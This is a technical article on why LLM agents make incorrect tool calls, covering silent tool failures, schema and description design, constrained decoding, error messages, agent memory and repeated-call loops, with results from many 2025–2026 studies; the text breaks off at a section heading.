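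Agents often failed to check the current state of an application before changing it. In one task, the shopping cart already contained a banana. The agent added the products it needed and went straight to checkout, so it bought the banana too. Each call had valid arguments, but the agent acted as if the cart were empty.

Other calls appear to succeed but return incomplete or misleading results, and the user gets no warning. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for these silent failures in ToolUniverse, a system that connects agents to scientific databases. They had a language model compare the databases' documentation and code to find suspected faults, then ran test queries through an agent. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases across 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures.

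Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the database's interface for other programs, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects this interface to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. For example, one wrapper dropped the identifiers an agent would need to look up the same genome in another database. The researchers chose cases where they already suspected a fault, so the rate of 91 out of 198 doesn't measure how often ordinary calls mislead an agent.

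The agent itself misread a result in only a handful of cases. One involved a score from ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on how proteins bind to DNA. The documentation defines the score as

$$\text{score} = -10 \log_{10} Q$$

where $Q$ is a measure of statistical significance, with smaller values being more significant. A score of 50 thus means that $Q$ is 0.00001. The agent described the score as a general measure of confidence. The call and the data were both correct, and only the interpretation was wrong.

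An agent may also get the blame for an argument that other code has changed. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied 40 open-source programs whose agents operate a screen by clicking and typing. They confirmed 335 failures in the code between the model and the screen. In one program, the model asked to scroll by 200 pixels and the code scrolled by 500. Another program crashed on the coordinates "x=331 y=79" because it expected a comma between them.

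Code that failed to recognise or parse the model's calls appeared in 63 percent of the programs, and code that changed the meaning of an argument in 25 percent. The study looked for faults of this kind, so it can't show how common they are compared with the model's own mistakes. But the results are a good reason to log both the argument the model wrote and the one the tool received, because rewriting the tool's description won't help if the two differ.

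### Is unfamiliarity really the cause?

An agent might fail with an unfamiliar tool because the tool is hard to use rather than because it is unfamiliar. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the task and the tool the same and changing only how the tool appears to the model.

Tool names alone can make a large difference to small models. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a test that slightly misspelled the tool names but left the descriptions intact. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 58.1 percent of the time with the original names and 37.1 percent with the misspelled ones. The drop would have been much smaller if the model had relied on the descriptions.

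Tajdini and colleagues trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters to call tools, then changed the tools in ways the models hadn't seen in training. Accuracy fell by nearly 25 percent. They then tried a training method that replaced tool names with neutral labels such as `function_01` and penalised the model for choosing differently when the same tools appeared under new labels. This recovered 10.5 percent without reducing accuracy on the original tools. The partial recovery supports their explanation that models learn to rely on names and other superficial cues.

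But renaming a parameter may do less damage than these results suggest. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) took requests from two existing benchmarks and made three changes at once: they renamed parameters, added outdated examples to the descriptions, and added tools that resembled the right one. On one benchmark, the model Qwen3.5-9B failed 22 of 300 requests that it had previously got right. On the other, where the changes were more aggressive, it failed 45 of 200.

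When the researchers tested each change separately on the first benchmark, the extra tools caused most of the harm, while renamed parameters and altered descriptions caused less. This makes sense if the model can copy a new parameter name from the definition but struggles to choose between two similar tools. Nearly all the new failures were invalid or incomplete calls, often with no tool name, rather than the plausible wrong values that dominate in *Agent Seer*. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how models choose tools than about how they guess values.

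These experiments mostly used open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. None tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models still lose accuracy when a familiar tool gets a new name. Some indirect evidence suggests that part of the problem has gone away. The Claude models made no malformed calls in *ComplexMCP*, even though its applications were invented for the benchmark. Adding up to 300 irrelevant tools hurt GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Stronger models therefore seem able to follow the formal rules of a new tool and to ignore irrelevant tools.

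A stronger model still can't copy a field name that isn't in its context. It can look the name up first, as the catalogue agent eventually did by requesting some specification sheets, but only if it detects that the name is missing.

A builder can find out which problem a particular model has by running the same tasks on four versions of the catalogue:

| | The field is "weight" | The field is "weight_g" |
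| --- | --- | --- |
| The definition doesn't list the fields | Guessing works | Guessing fails |
| The definition lists the fields | Guessing and reading both work | Only reading works |

If the wrong calls disappear once the definition lists "weight_g", the agent was only missing information. If the agent still writes "weight", it is following habit instead of the definition, and renaming the field may be the better fix.

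## Designing and documenting tools so that agents call them correctly

The catalogue agent's failed run began with a wrong type and a guessed field name, and it ended with an answer that ignored the stock level. It's better to look at what `filter` does before rewriting its description, because some of these mistakes disappear when the tool returns something else.

### Deciding what the tool does

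Only `search` returned stock levels and only `filter` returned weights, so the agent had to combine a result from round 2 with one from round 7, which it failed to do. If `filter` had returned the stock level next to the weight, the last result before the answer would have been "Tern, 430 grams, out of stock".

The two tools also overlap, since `search` accepts "jacket under 500 grams" even though it ignores the weight. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists overlapping tools among the causes of wrong calls, along with ambiguous names and missing argument types. A builder who can't merge two overlapping tools can at least state in each description which requests should go to the other tool.

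### Names, types and the description

The original definition of `filter` had one sentence of description and three parameters of type string. Here is a better version:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "filter",
  "description": "Return products whose field meets a condition. Use this for limits on weight, price or stock, and use search for free text. Each product comes with its price, weight and stock level. Returns the total number of matches and at most 20 products.",
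  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "field": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["category", "price_usd", "size", "stock", "weight_g"],
        "description": "weight_g is in grams. stock is the number of items available."
      },
      "operator": {"type": "string", "enum": ["=", "<", ">"]},
      "value": {
        "type": ["number", "string"],
        "description": "A number for price_usd, stock and weight_g, e.g. 500. Text for category and size, e.g. jackets."
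      }
    },
    "required": ["field", "operator", "value"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The most useful part of the definition is the list of allowed values (`enum`) under `field`. With it, the agent doesn't have to guess between "weight" and "weight_g", and the "g" in "weight_g" gives the unit. The harness should read the list from the database when it builds the definition, because a handwritten list goes out of date as soon as someone renames a field. A catalogue with hundreds of fields needs a different arrangement, such as a second tool that looks up field names.

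The type of `value` depends on the field, and this simple schema doesn't enforce that, so the tool has to check it. The schema also accepts 0.5 from a model that wrongly assumes the unit is kilograms, because 0.5 is a valid number. The description's last sentence helps with misread results, because an agent that receives both the total and the 20 products has less reason to tell a customer that the shop sells only 20.

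The new definition is perhaps 200 tokens longer. The model processes it in every round, so it adds 10,000 tokens over fifty rounds. The repeated call in round 4 of the failed run used about 15,700 tokens, so the longer definition saves tokens overall if it prevents a single call like that.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, illustrate the same kind of repair with a tool for share prices. The original description called for either a period, such as "1mo", or "start and end", but it never declared start and end as parameters or gave a date format. When users asked about a few weeks in the past, the model requested several years of prices. A revised version declared `start_date` and `end_date` in yyyy-mm-dd format, and the model then requested only the days it needed.

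### What better descriptions gain and cost

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. Anyone can publish one, so many agents depend on tool descriptions that the agents' builders didn't write.

Most of these descriptions are thin. Hasan and colleagues had three language models grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers, and 97 percent had at least one defect. About 90 percent didn't state the tool's limitations, and 56 percent didn't make its purpose clear. PayPal's tool for creating invoices had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Descriptions from companies' official servers were no better than those from volunteers' servers. The grading was strict, and a simple tool may not need a long description, so the 97 percent figure probably overstates the harm.

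Documentation of a tool's output format is rarer and may matter more, because agents often misread results. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 234 of 1,856 MCP tools declared their output format.

Descriptions affect which tool a model picks. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), when several servers offered the same function, the one whose description followed the standard was selected 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But a model can pick a tool and still get its arguments wrong.

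Hasan and colleagues tested whether better tool descriptions help agents finish tasks. They had a model rewrite the descriptions, partly from records of real calls, and then ran four models on 231 tasks in six subject areas. Results improved in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and area and got worse in 4. The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67 percent.

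The model rereads its history in every round, so the total number of tokens read grows faster than the number of rounds. In the catalogue example, going from 30 rounds to 50 multiplies the tokens read by 2.7.

Some of the gain may come from differences in the setup rather than from the descriptions. For three of the four models, the researchers used results published by the benchmark's makers instead of rerunning the benchmark with the original descriptions. They also replaced the web search tool.

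Shorter tool descriptions often worked as well as full ones. Leaving out the examples made no significant difference, and no single combination of parts was best for every model and area. It seems sensible to start with the tool's purpose, limitations and parameters, and add an example only if traces show that the model needs one.

### Checking a call before it runs

A formal schema lets the harness reject a bad call before the tool runs. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether schemas also help the model write better calls. They compared three ways of presenting the same tools:

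- documentation in ordinary prose
- a formal schema in JSON Schema, the format used for `filter` above
- the same schema, plus error messages that identify the faulty field and what it should contain

The prose and the schemas were generated from the same source, so both contained the same rules. This control matters because a schema often outperforms prose simply by including more information.

The agent had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system by reading logs, measurements, configuration files and code. It had eight tasks and a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The only model was Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is tiny by current standards. The experiment used three random seeds and had 288 runs in total, of which the researchers excluded 12 because the model timed out.

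Sigdel and Baral distinguished three types of failure: interface misuse, semantic misuse, and valid calls that can't run, for instance because the file doesn't exist. They wrote out acceptable sequences of calls for each task and counted a valid call as semantic misuse if it fitted none of them.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface misuse | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
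| Valid calls that couldn't run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas cut the number of malformed calls by almost a third, but the agent solved no tasks under any condition. The three kinds of failure totalled about 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with schemas, so nearly all the calls that schemas fixed were still useless. A call reaches the semantic check only if it passes the formal one, so fixing its form can reveal that it was already pointless. The result therefore doesn't mean that schemas made the model's judgement worse.

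The detailed error messages didn't change any of these averages. But because there were no successes, the experiment couldn't show whether such messages help an agent recover. A larger model might also use them better.

The result has limited bearing on current agents because the strongest models in *ComplexMCP* made no malformed calls. For these models, a schema is useful mainly because it can turn semantic misuse into interface misuse. For example, once the definition of `filter` lists the allowed fields, a call with the unlisted field "weight" breaks a formal rule, and the harness can reject it.

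Constrained decoding goes further and prevents the model from writing an invalid call in the first place. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. A program alongside the model works out which tokens could still lead to a call that obeys the schema. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest:

$$p'(t \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in V(x)} p(u \mid x)} & \text{if } t \in V(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

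Here $x$ is the text so far, $p(t \mid x)$ is the model's own probability for the next token $t$, and $V(x)$ is the set of tokens that the schema still allows.

Suppose the model has written `weight` as the start of the field name. For what comes next, it assigns a probability of 90 percent to a closing quotation mark, 6 percent to `_g` and 4 percent to everything else. The list of fields contains "weight_g" but not "weight", so the closing quotation mark is ruled out and `_g` gets 100 percent. The call is certain to match the schema unless a length limit cuts it off.

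This procedure doesn't check whether the call makes sense, so it still accepts 0.5 as a weight in grams. Worse, the constraint can hide a mistake that would otherwise cause an error. Suppose a customer wants a jacket with a wool lining, and the catalogue has no field for linings. Without the constraint, the model might write "lining" and get an error. The constraint forces it to pick a listed field, perhaps "category", and the call runs. Adding an allowed value such as "not_listed", which makes the tool return an explanation, lets the model avoid choosing a wrong field.

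### Accepting a near miss

A tool can also tolerate small mistakes. Some corrections are safe because they can't change the meaning, such as changing the text "40" to the number 40 or "Weight-G" to "weight_g". Guessing which field the model meant is riskier.

One way to guess is to count how many single-character changes turn one word into the other. "weight" becomes "weight_g" with two additions. If the shop starts selling tents and someone adds a "height" field, this method picks that field, because a single substitution turns "weight" into "height". The tool then returns every product less than 500 units tall, and the agent recommends one of them as a light jacket. Python's standard function for finding close matches prefers "weight_g", because it compares the length of the shared text with the total length of both words. The choice of field therefore depends on the matching method rather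 than on what the customer wants.

A silent wrong match is worse than an empty list, because the trace shows a successful call. If the tool substitutes a field, it should therefore report the substitution in its result. It's safer still to refuse the call and return the closest candidates:

```json
{
  "error": "unknown_field",
  "received": "weight",
  "closest_fields": ["weight_g", "height"],
  "next_step": "Call filter again with the exact field name."
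}
```

The model has the customer's request in its context, so it can choose between the two much better than a string comparison can. Letting it choose takes one more round. Even at round 50 of the catalogue run, rereading the 101,000 tokens costs about two cents with caching. A builder might accept a reported substitution to save that round for tools that only read data, but a tool that deletes files or sends payments should never substitute a guess.

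### What an error message should return

The message above contains what an agent needs for a second attempt: which argument was wrong, what the tool received and what would work. The agent also needs to know whether trying again can help. If a service is briefly overloaded, the agent should pause and repeat the call, but if the agent lacks permission, repeating the call wastes money.

Empty results also need an explanation. If the agent asks for products under 0.5 grams when it means 0.5 kilograms, the tool could return "0 matches; the lightest product weighs 430 grams" instead of an empty list. The agent could then easily see that it had used the wrong unit, a mistake no schema would have caught.

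In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 14 models recover from errors. They took correct sequences of tool calls, planted an error at a random step and examined what each model did next. Some errors were in the call, such as a wrong argument, and others came from outside, such as a service that timed out.

GPT-4o had the best overall score. When it had to correct a faulty call, it chose the right tool 86 percent of the time and the right arguments 80 percent of the time. After an outside failure, it usually stopped repeating the call, but it chose the right next tool only 54 percent of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents probably do better.

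Another finding, likely to hold up longer, is that models had more trouble noticing and fixing calls to the wrong tool with valid arguments, which often produced no error. Invalid tool names and parameters usually triggered an explicit error, which made recovery easier. So a tool that rejects a doubtful call can be more useful to an agent than one that returns a plausible result.

Huang and colleagues also made the tasks harder in four ways. A long unrelated conversation before the request hurt performance the most. Good tool descriptions matter, but they can't make up for an overcrowded context. Deliberately worse documentation, which was also longer, hurt performance the least, and a few models did slightly better with it.

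### Faults that no description can repair

Sometimes the agent makes a correct call and the server mishandles it. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, collected bug reports from 279 projects that contained MCP servers. They read the 407 that concerned MCP itself and sorted the faults by where each arose.

| Where the fault arose | Faults | Example |
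| --- | --- | --- |
| Between the server and its tools | 133 | The declared parameters don't match what the tool accepts |
| Between the server and the agent's application | 120 | The application looks for the server at the wrong address |
| In the server's own setup | 115 | A required software library is missing |
| In the documentation | 29 | |
| In ordinary program code | 22 | |

Some of these faults look like an agent's mistakes. In 14 cases, the declared schema didn't match the actual inputs, and in another 7, the tool's interface was out of date or misread its arguments. In 5 cases, the server recorded an operation as successful although it had no effect. An agent that follows the definition exactly will still fail in these situations, and it may keep trying different arguments even though it made no mistake.

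Other servers returned more data than the model's context could hold. Only 18 of the 419 faults concerned how servers handled results, but two-thirds of the developers Taraghi and colleagues surveyed had encountered this type of fault, more than any other. The table counts only faults that someone reported and fixed, so it is a poor guide to how often each fault disrupts a run.

Before rewriting a description, a builder should call the tool directly, without a model, using valid arguments. If `filter("weight_g", "<", 500)` fails or returns the wrong products, the fault is in the server. The builder can also send a few calls that ought to fail, to see whether the error messages are understandable.

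### Learning a tool from earlier runs

By round 6 of its failed run, the catalogue agent had found that the field is called "weight_g". The next customer's run starts without that information, so the agent has to find it again. A harness can save such details and add them to the model's context in later runs.

Tool-graph memory records which tool followed which in successful runs and uses that record to suggest the next tool. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) compared two such systems with short written insights about what to do and what to avoid. They tested nine open models on two benchmarks, giving 18 comparisons with an agent that had no memory.

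The first graph system, ToolNet, showed the agent only the tools that had previously followed the last one it used. It did significantly worse than an agent with no memory in 12 of the 18 comparisons. The second, H-EPM, kept all the tools available and suggested two of them. It did significantly better in four comparisons, but it used 2.7 times as many model calls on one benchmark. Written insights did significantly better in nine comparisons and significantly worse in one, with hardly any extra calls.

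H-EPM's suggestions contributed little even where it helped. With Mistral-Small, the score on one benchmark rose from 0.545 without memory to 0.603 with H-EPM. When Hwang and colleagues removed the suggestions but kept the rest of the system, it was 0.602. An agent with no memory scored 0.594 if the prompt told it not to give up before trying the available tools. Most of the benefit apparently came from making more attempts. (The same instruction could do harm in an agent that already repeats itself.)

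Even an agent that always received the correct next tool scored only 0.682. It still gave up too soon, called tools in the wrong order or filled in the wrong arguments. Unlike a graph of tool names, a written insight can address those problems, for example with an instruction to look up a holiday's date before using it in another call.

But written lessons can also make an agent worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had a model turn 128 successful runs in a simulated web shop into eight reusable routines. The eighth told the agent to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared. It didn't define "suitable" or limit the number of pages. The researchers then tested the agent on 50 shopping tasks, both with all eight routines and with the eighth removed.

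| | GPT-5.4-mini, all eight | GPT-5.4-mini, without paging | GPT-5-mini, all eight | GPT-5-mini, without paging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 7 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Page turns | 421 | 181 | 559 | 246 |
| Runs that bought something | 14 | 21 | 28 | 33 |

Page turns fell by more than half with both models, but each version ran only once, so the exact gains are uncertain. The routine had come entirely from successful runs. Turning the page had presumably been right in some of them, and the summary included that action but left out the reason to stop. An exact-match loop detector would miss this failure, because every page shows different products.

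Repeated rewriting can damage a memory further. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 33 visual puzzles and had it update its notes after each one. The model had solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts without notes. Its average success rate was 58.5 percent without notes, 55.1 percent after one pass through the solutions and 38.5 percent after ten. In its notes, the model merged lessons from unrelated problems and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Any agent could make these errors, although this experiment used puzzles rather than tool calls.

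Stronger models don't entirely avoid this. When agents managed their own notes over 400 steps, GPT-5.5's score rose from 78 to 80 percent and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40 to 58 percent and then fell to 48, which was still better than having no notes.

An alternative is to keep the records of earlier runs and write new advice for each task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents that discarded this advice after use with agents that stored it. Discarding it worked better in all four tests. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 percent of the time when it discarded the advice and 26.7 percent when it kept it. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded 96.0 and 92.7 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that bad advice leads to bad runs, which then become the evidence for more bad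 advice.

A wrong rule doesn't always do much immediate harm, however. In a separate test on 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps, the agent succeeded on 23 percent with no stored skills, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones. It completed only one fewer task with wrong skills than with none. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) found one shopping task where an outdated routine accompanied a wrong answer, but 18 follow-up tests showed no consistent pattern.

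Facts about a tool can also go out of date. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents a fact in one session, changed it in a later one and then set a task that required the current version. Memories that overwrote the old fact led to success in 70 to 100 percent of cases. Memories that stored every version and retrieved the most similar text ranged from 30 to 95 percent, depending on the model. In one set of tests, retrieval did find the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. (The automatic scoring missed some cases where the agent had used the value in a different format.)

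Stored routines therefore need maintenance like any other software. *Learning to Remember* (2026) recommends validating and versioning them, with a way to retire them or roll them back. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), almost no existing system rechecks a stored routine when an agent reuses it.

A lesson about a tool's interface can usually go in the tool's definition instead of a memory system. For example, if the agent has to discover the name "weight_g" in run after run, the builder can add it to the definition of `filter`. Every later run then starts with that name, and the harness can reject any call that gets it wrong.

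## Why agents repeat calls they have already made

The catalogue agent probably wouldn't have made the failed call in round 3 if the definition of `filter` had listed "weight_g". That omission doesn't explain why the agent sent exactly the same call again in round 4. The empty list was still in its context, and it was the last thing the agent had read.

Agents also sometimes repeat a call because the harness has removed the earlier one from the context, or because the result looks incomplete. A builder needs to know the cause, because restoring a removed call won't help an agent that ignores the calls still in its context.

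### How often it happens

Otani and colleagues gave four models 3,044 questions, three times each. Some required querying a knowledge base, a database of facts about people, places and things. The others combined up to five HotpotQA questions, which the agent answered by searching Wikipedia.

Each model was tested in two versions. One worked step by step, and the other planned all its calls in advance and replanned only when a call failed or returned nothing valid. Both versions had the same tools, the same ten worked examples and a limit of 30 calls. Their prompts differed only in the instruction to write one action or the whole plan.

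The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent called the same tool with the same arguments at least twice, whatever the result. GrailQA is one of the knowledge-base datasets.

| | GrailQA, step by step | GrailQA, planning ahead | HotpotQA, step by step | HotpotQA, planning ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
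| GPT-5-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.3% | 1.9% | 45.5% | 5.9% |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act, and they repeated calls far more than the other two models. So repetition isn't just a weakness of less capable models. The tool also matters. When a name didn't match anything in the knowledge base, the tool returned the ten closest names, whereas the Wikipedia search returned an answer only if it found supporting evidence. A failed search may have given the agent less information for choosing its next call, which could be why GPT-5-mini repeated calls so much more on HotpotQA. When the search retrieved only one document, Gemini-3-Flash repeated a call in 66.9 percent of tasks when it worked step by step and in 13.9 percent when it planned ahead.

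*TIDE* (2026) paints a more reassuring picture of strong models. It covers 17 models in five simulated environments, including a web shop and FrozenLake, a grid that the agent has to cross without falling into holes. Its measure, the loop ratio, starts from cycles, in which the agent leaves a state and comes back to it, or acts without changing anything. If the agent then goes through the same cycle again straight away, those actions count as a loop:

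$$\text{loop ratio} = \frac{\text{actions spent repeating the previous cycle}}{\text{all actions}}$$

An agent that moves left, right, left and right has spent half its actions looping. In FrozenLake, the small model Mistral-7B spent 63.3 percent of its actions looping, while the DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models never exceeded 1 percent in any environment. Larger models in the same family usually looped less. In the web shop, Qwen3-4B spent 36.7 percent of its actions looping and Qwen3-30B spent 5.7 percent, but in FrozenLake the larger model looped slightly more (37.7 percent compared with 32.0).

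The two measures aren't comparable. If an agent repeats one call in a run of twenty, Otani and colleagues count the whole run as repetitive, but the repeat makes up at most 5 percent of the actions in *TIDE*. The Gemini models were also from different generations. Newer Gemini models do loop. Chen and colleagues, whose rule the loop detector uses, kept the full history in context and found loops in 21.3 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves through tool calls.

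### Why planning ahead might help

Otani and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents that plan ahead repeat themselves less. First, such an agent makes a new decision only after a failure, so it has fewer chances to make a shortsighted retry. Second, when it replans, it has to write out a complete plan for reaching the answer, which may lead it to change its strategy instead of just the next call.

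The second reason seems to matter more. The repeats the researchers describe typically follow a failed call, when both kinds of agent get to make a new decision. Their example with the film directors John Schlesinger and Barbara Albert fits this. The step-by-step agent asked only about Schlesinger and eventually resubmitted a failed query. In the printed part of its reasoning before the repeat, it described its initial searches as under way, although three had already failed. The agent that planned ahead asked about both directors, and after each error it reworded its queries or turned to the other director.

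The experiment doesn't separate the two reasons. A researcher could separate them by having an agent write a complete plan in every round but carry out only the first call. If writing a complete plan is what helps, that agent should repeat calls about as rarely as one that plans ahead. Qwen3-235B is an exception that still needs explaining, because on most of the datasets it repeated calls slightly more often when it planned ahead.

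### When the record is missing

A long run may not fit in the context window, so many harnesses use compaction, which replaces part of the history with a model-written summary. Chen and colleagues tested how compaction affects loops, meaning repeated calls that return the same result. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, their harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and summarized the rest. They prompted the summarizing model to keep the calls and their results.

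| Share of runs with a loop | Full history | With compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows cover only tasks that ran long enough to trigger compaction, which happened at 1,400 tokens for those models. Including the other tasks would add short, easy runs that rarely loop. Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, possibly because it uses so little of its history that losing part of it changes nothing.

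These compaction thresholds are far below what current models can hold, and the catalogue agent passes 4,096 tokens in its second round. Qwen3-8B looped in 51.0 percent of runs with a threshold of 8,192 tokens and in 64.7 percent with one of 2,048, so an agent that compacts its history less often should also loop less often. It is unknown how large the reduction would be with a threshold of 100,000 tokens.

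To test whether the missing record caused the repeated calls, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from compacted runs, each ending just before the agent's next call. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest call and its result and one without. Qwen3-8B generated the next call eight times from each version. It repeated the latest call 3.3 percent of the time when the record was included and 48.8 percent when it was left out.

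The two versions differed only in that record, so this is good evidence that the record caused the difference. The result also fits the argument in *Feedback That Backfires* about deleting failed calls. The record can be short. In a separate test at points where the agent had looped, the repeat rate was 15.3 percent with the original record, 17.6 percent with a single line stating the call and its result, and 43.3 percent with no record.

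### When the agent doesn't use the record

Lost records can't explain every loop, because Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs even with its full history. In 25.2 percent of the compacted runs, it repeated a call whose full text was still in its context. In another 32.1 percent, compaction had replaced every call it repeated with a summary. The 25.2 percent is close to the 29.0 percent with full history, so compaction seems to add a second group of loops to those that occur without it.

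It may seem odd that an agent repeats a visible call only 3.3 percent of the time yet loops in more than a quarter of its runs. But small chances add up. Runs with the full history lasted about 12 steps on average. If the chance of a repeat were 3.3 percent at each of them, the share of runs with at least one repeat would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^{12} \approx 33\%$$

The real chance varies from step to step, and the 3.3 percent covers only the latest call. But the calculation shows that an agent can use its records correctly nearly every time and still loop in many of its runs.

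Chen and colleagues also tested how the effect of a record changes over a run. They took 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped and rebuilt the context in six ways.

| What the context contained | Chance of making the call |
| --- | --- |
| The history before the agent first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same, with a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same, with a note that also gave the result | 29.0% |
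| The history up to just after the first call | 4.9% |
| The full history up to the loop | 16.5% |
| The full history without the record of the first call | 53.3% |

Right after making the call, the agent rarely made it again. By the point where it had looped, the chance was more than three times as high, although the record was still there. Later rounds had apparently weakened its effect. (All the rates are high because the researchers chose points where the agent really had looped.)

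The agent could also partly tell useless repeats from reasonable ones. At 80 other points, trying the call again made sense because the same call had earlier returned a different result. Seeing the record at these points only lowered the chance of another call from 68.4 to 51.7 percent.

Larger models on more realistic work also go back to things they have already read. In *MEMTRACK*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) built 47 simulated software projects with chat messages, work tickets and code. The agent had to answer a series of questions about each project without knowing the later questions in advance. A model then judged which calls were redundant, including those whose results an earlier call had already covered. It marked about 21 percent of GPT-5's calls and about 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as redundant.

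Deshpande and colleagues describe three patterns:

- An agent lists all the tickets, then lists them again with a limit of 100.
- It asks for 50 messages from a channel, then for 100.
- After a gap of three or more turns, it fetches something it has already read. One GPT-5 agent opened the same ticket on its 8th and 25th calls.

Asking for 50 messages and then 100 is often sensible, because the agent can't know in advance how many it needs. Fetching a ticket again after 17 calls looks more like the fading effect in Qwen3-8B, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. A new question may depend on a detail that didn't matter before, and fetching the ticket again puts it at the end of the context, where the agent may find it easier to use.

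An exact-match detector would catch only the reopened ticket. Giving the agents a separate memory tool didn't help. They mostly fetched the information again instead of looking it up in memory, and the share of redundant calls changed by no more than a percentage point.

### Do agents copy themselves?

A language model predicts text, and text often continues the way it began. An agent whose context contains the same call three times might therefore make it a fourth time simply because the earlier calls make another one a likely continuation.

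In experiments by Chen and colleagues, showing Qwen3-8B an earlier call made it much less likely to make that call again. This is evidence against copying from the history as an explanation for the first repeat, because copying should have made another call more likely. The experiments don't show what happens once a loop is under way. Someone could test this by putting one, two or five copies of a useless call into the same history and measuring whether the chance of another goes up or down.

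There is some indirect evidence that agents copy earlier calls. When Qwen3-8B had the full history, loops made up 2.3 percent of its first five steps and 13.9 percent of steps 16 to 20. Copying could cause that rise, but so could old records losing their effect. Hard tasks could also cause it, because runs that reach step 16 are mostly the ones in trouble.

### Overconfidence and falling entropy

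*TIDE* links loops to overconfidence. The evidence is the entropy of the model's choice of action, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability the model gives to action $a$. If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, it is about 0.24 bits. In *TIDE*, the entropy was markedly lower on looping steps than on other steps, which means the models concentrated their probability on fewer actions when they were repeating themselves.

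Low entropy doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loop. A model also has low entropy when it is confident and right. And a call that is already in the context may be easy to predict, so the repetition could be causing the low entropy rather than resulting from it.

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They compared the entropy of each looping agent's recent actions with that of agents that weren't looping. The entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agents started repeating themselves, so exact copying can't have caused the early part of the decline. But the agents' actions may already have been growing more alike without being identical.

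If a narrow choice of actions causes loops, making the choice more random should reduce them. Builders can do this by raising the temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance. The results conflict:

- Duan and colleagues adjusted the temperature during the run. The loop rate fell from 26.7 to 22.9 percent with one model and from 13.7 to 8.2 percent with another.
- Chen and colleagues used a fixed temperature of 0.7 instead of always taking the likeliest word. Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 57.3 to 63.3 percent.

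The experiments' settings differed in several ways. Qwen3-8B was working from summaries, and random choices can't restore a record that a summary left out. So overconfidence explains at most some of the loops, and most of those in the first experiment continued after the change.

Duan and colleagues also found that summarizing the history reduced looping, to 24.5 percent with the first model and 9.6 percent with the second. That looks like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. A possible explanation is that a summary removes both the record of what the agent has done and the long run of similar actions that may be drawing it into a loop. If the agent is already stuck, removing those similar actions could help more than losing the record hurts.

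### Results that invite another try

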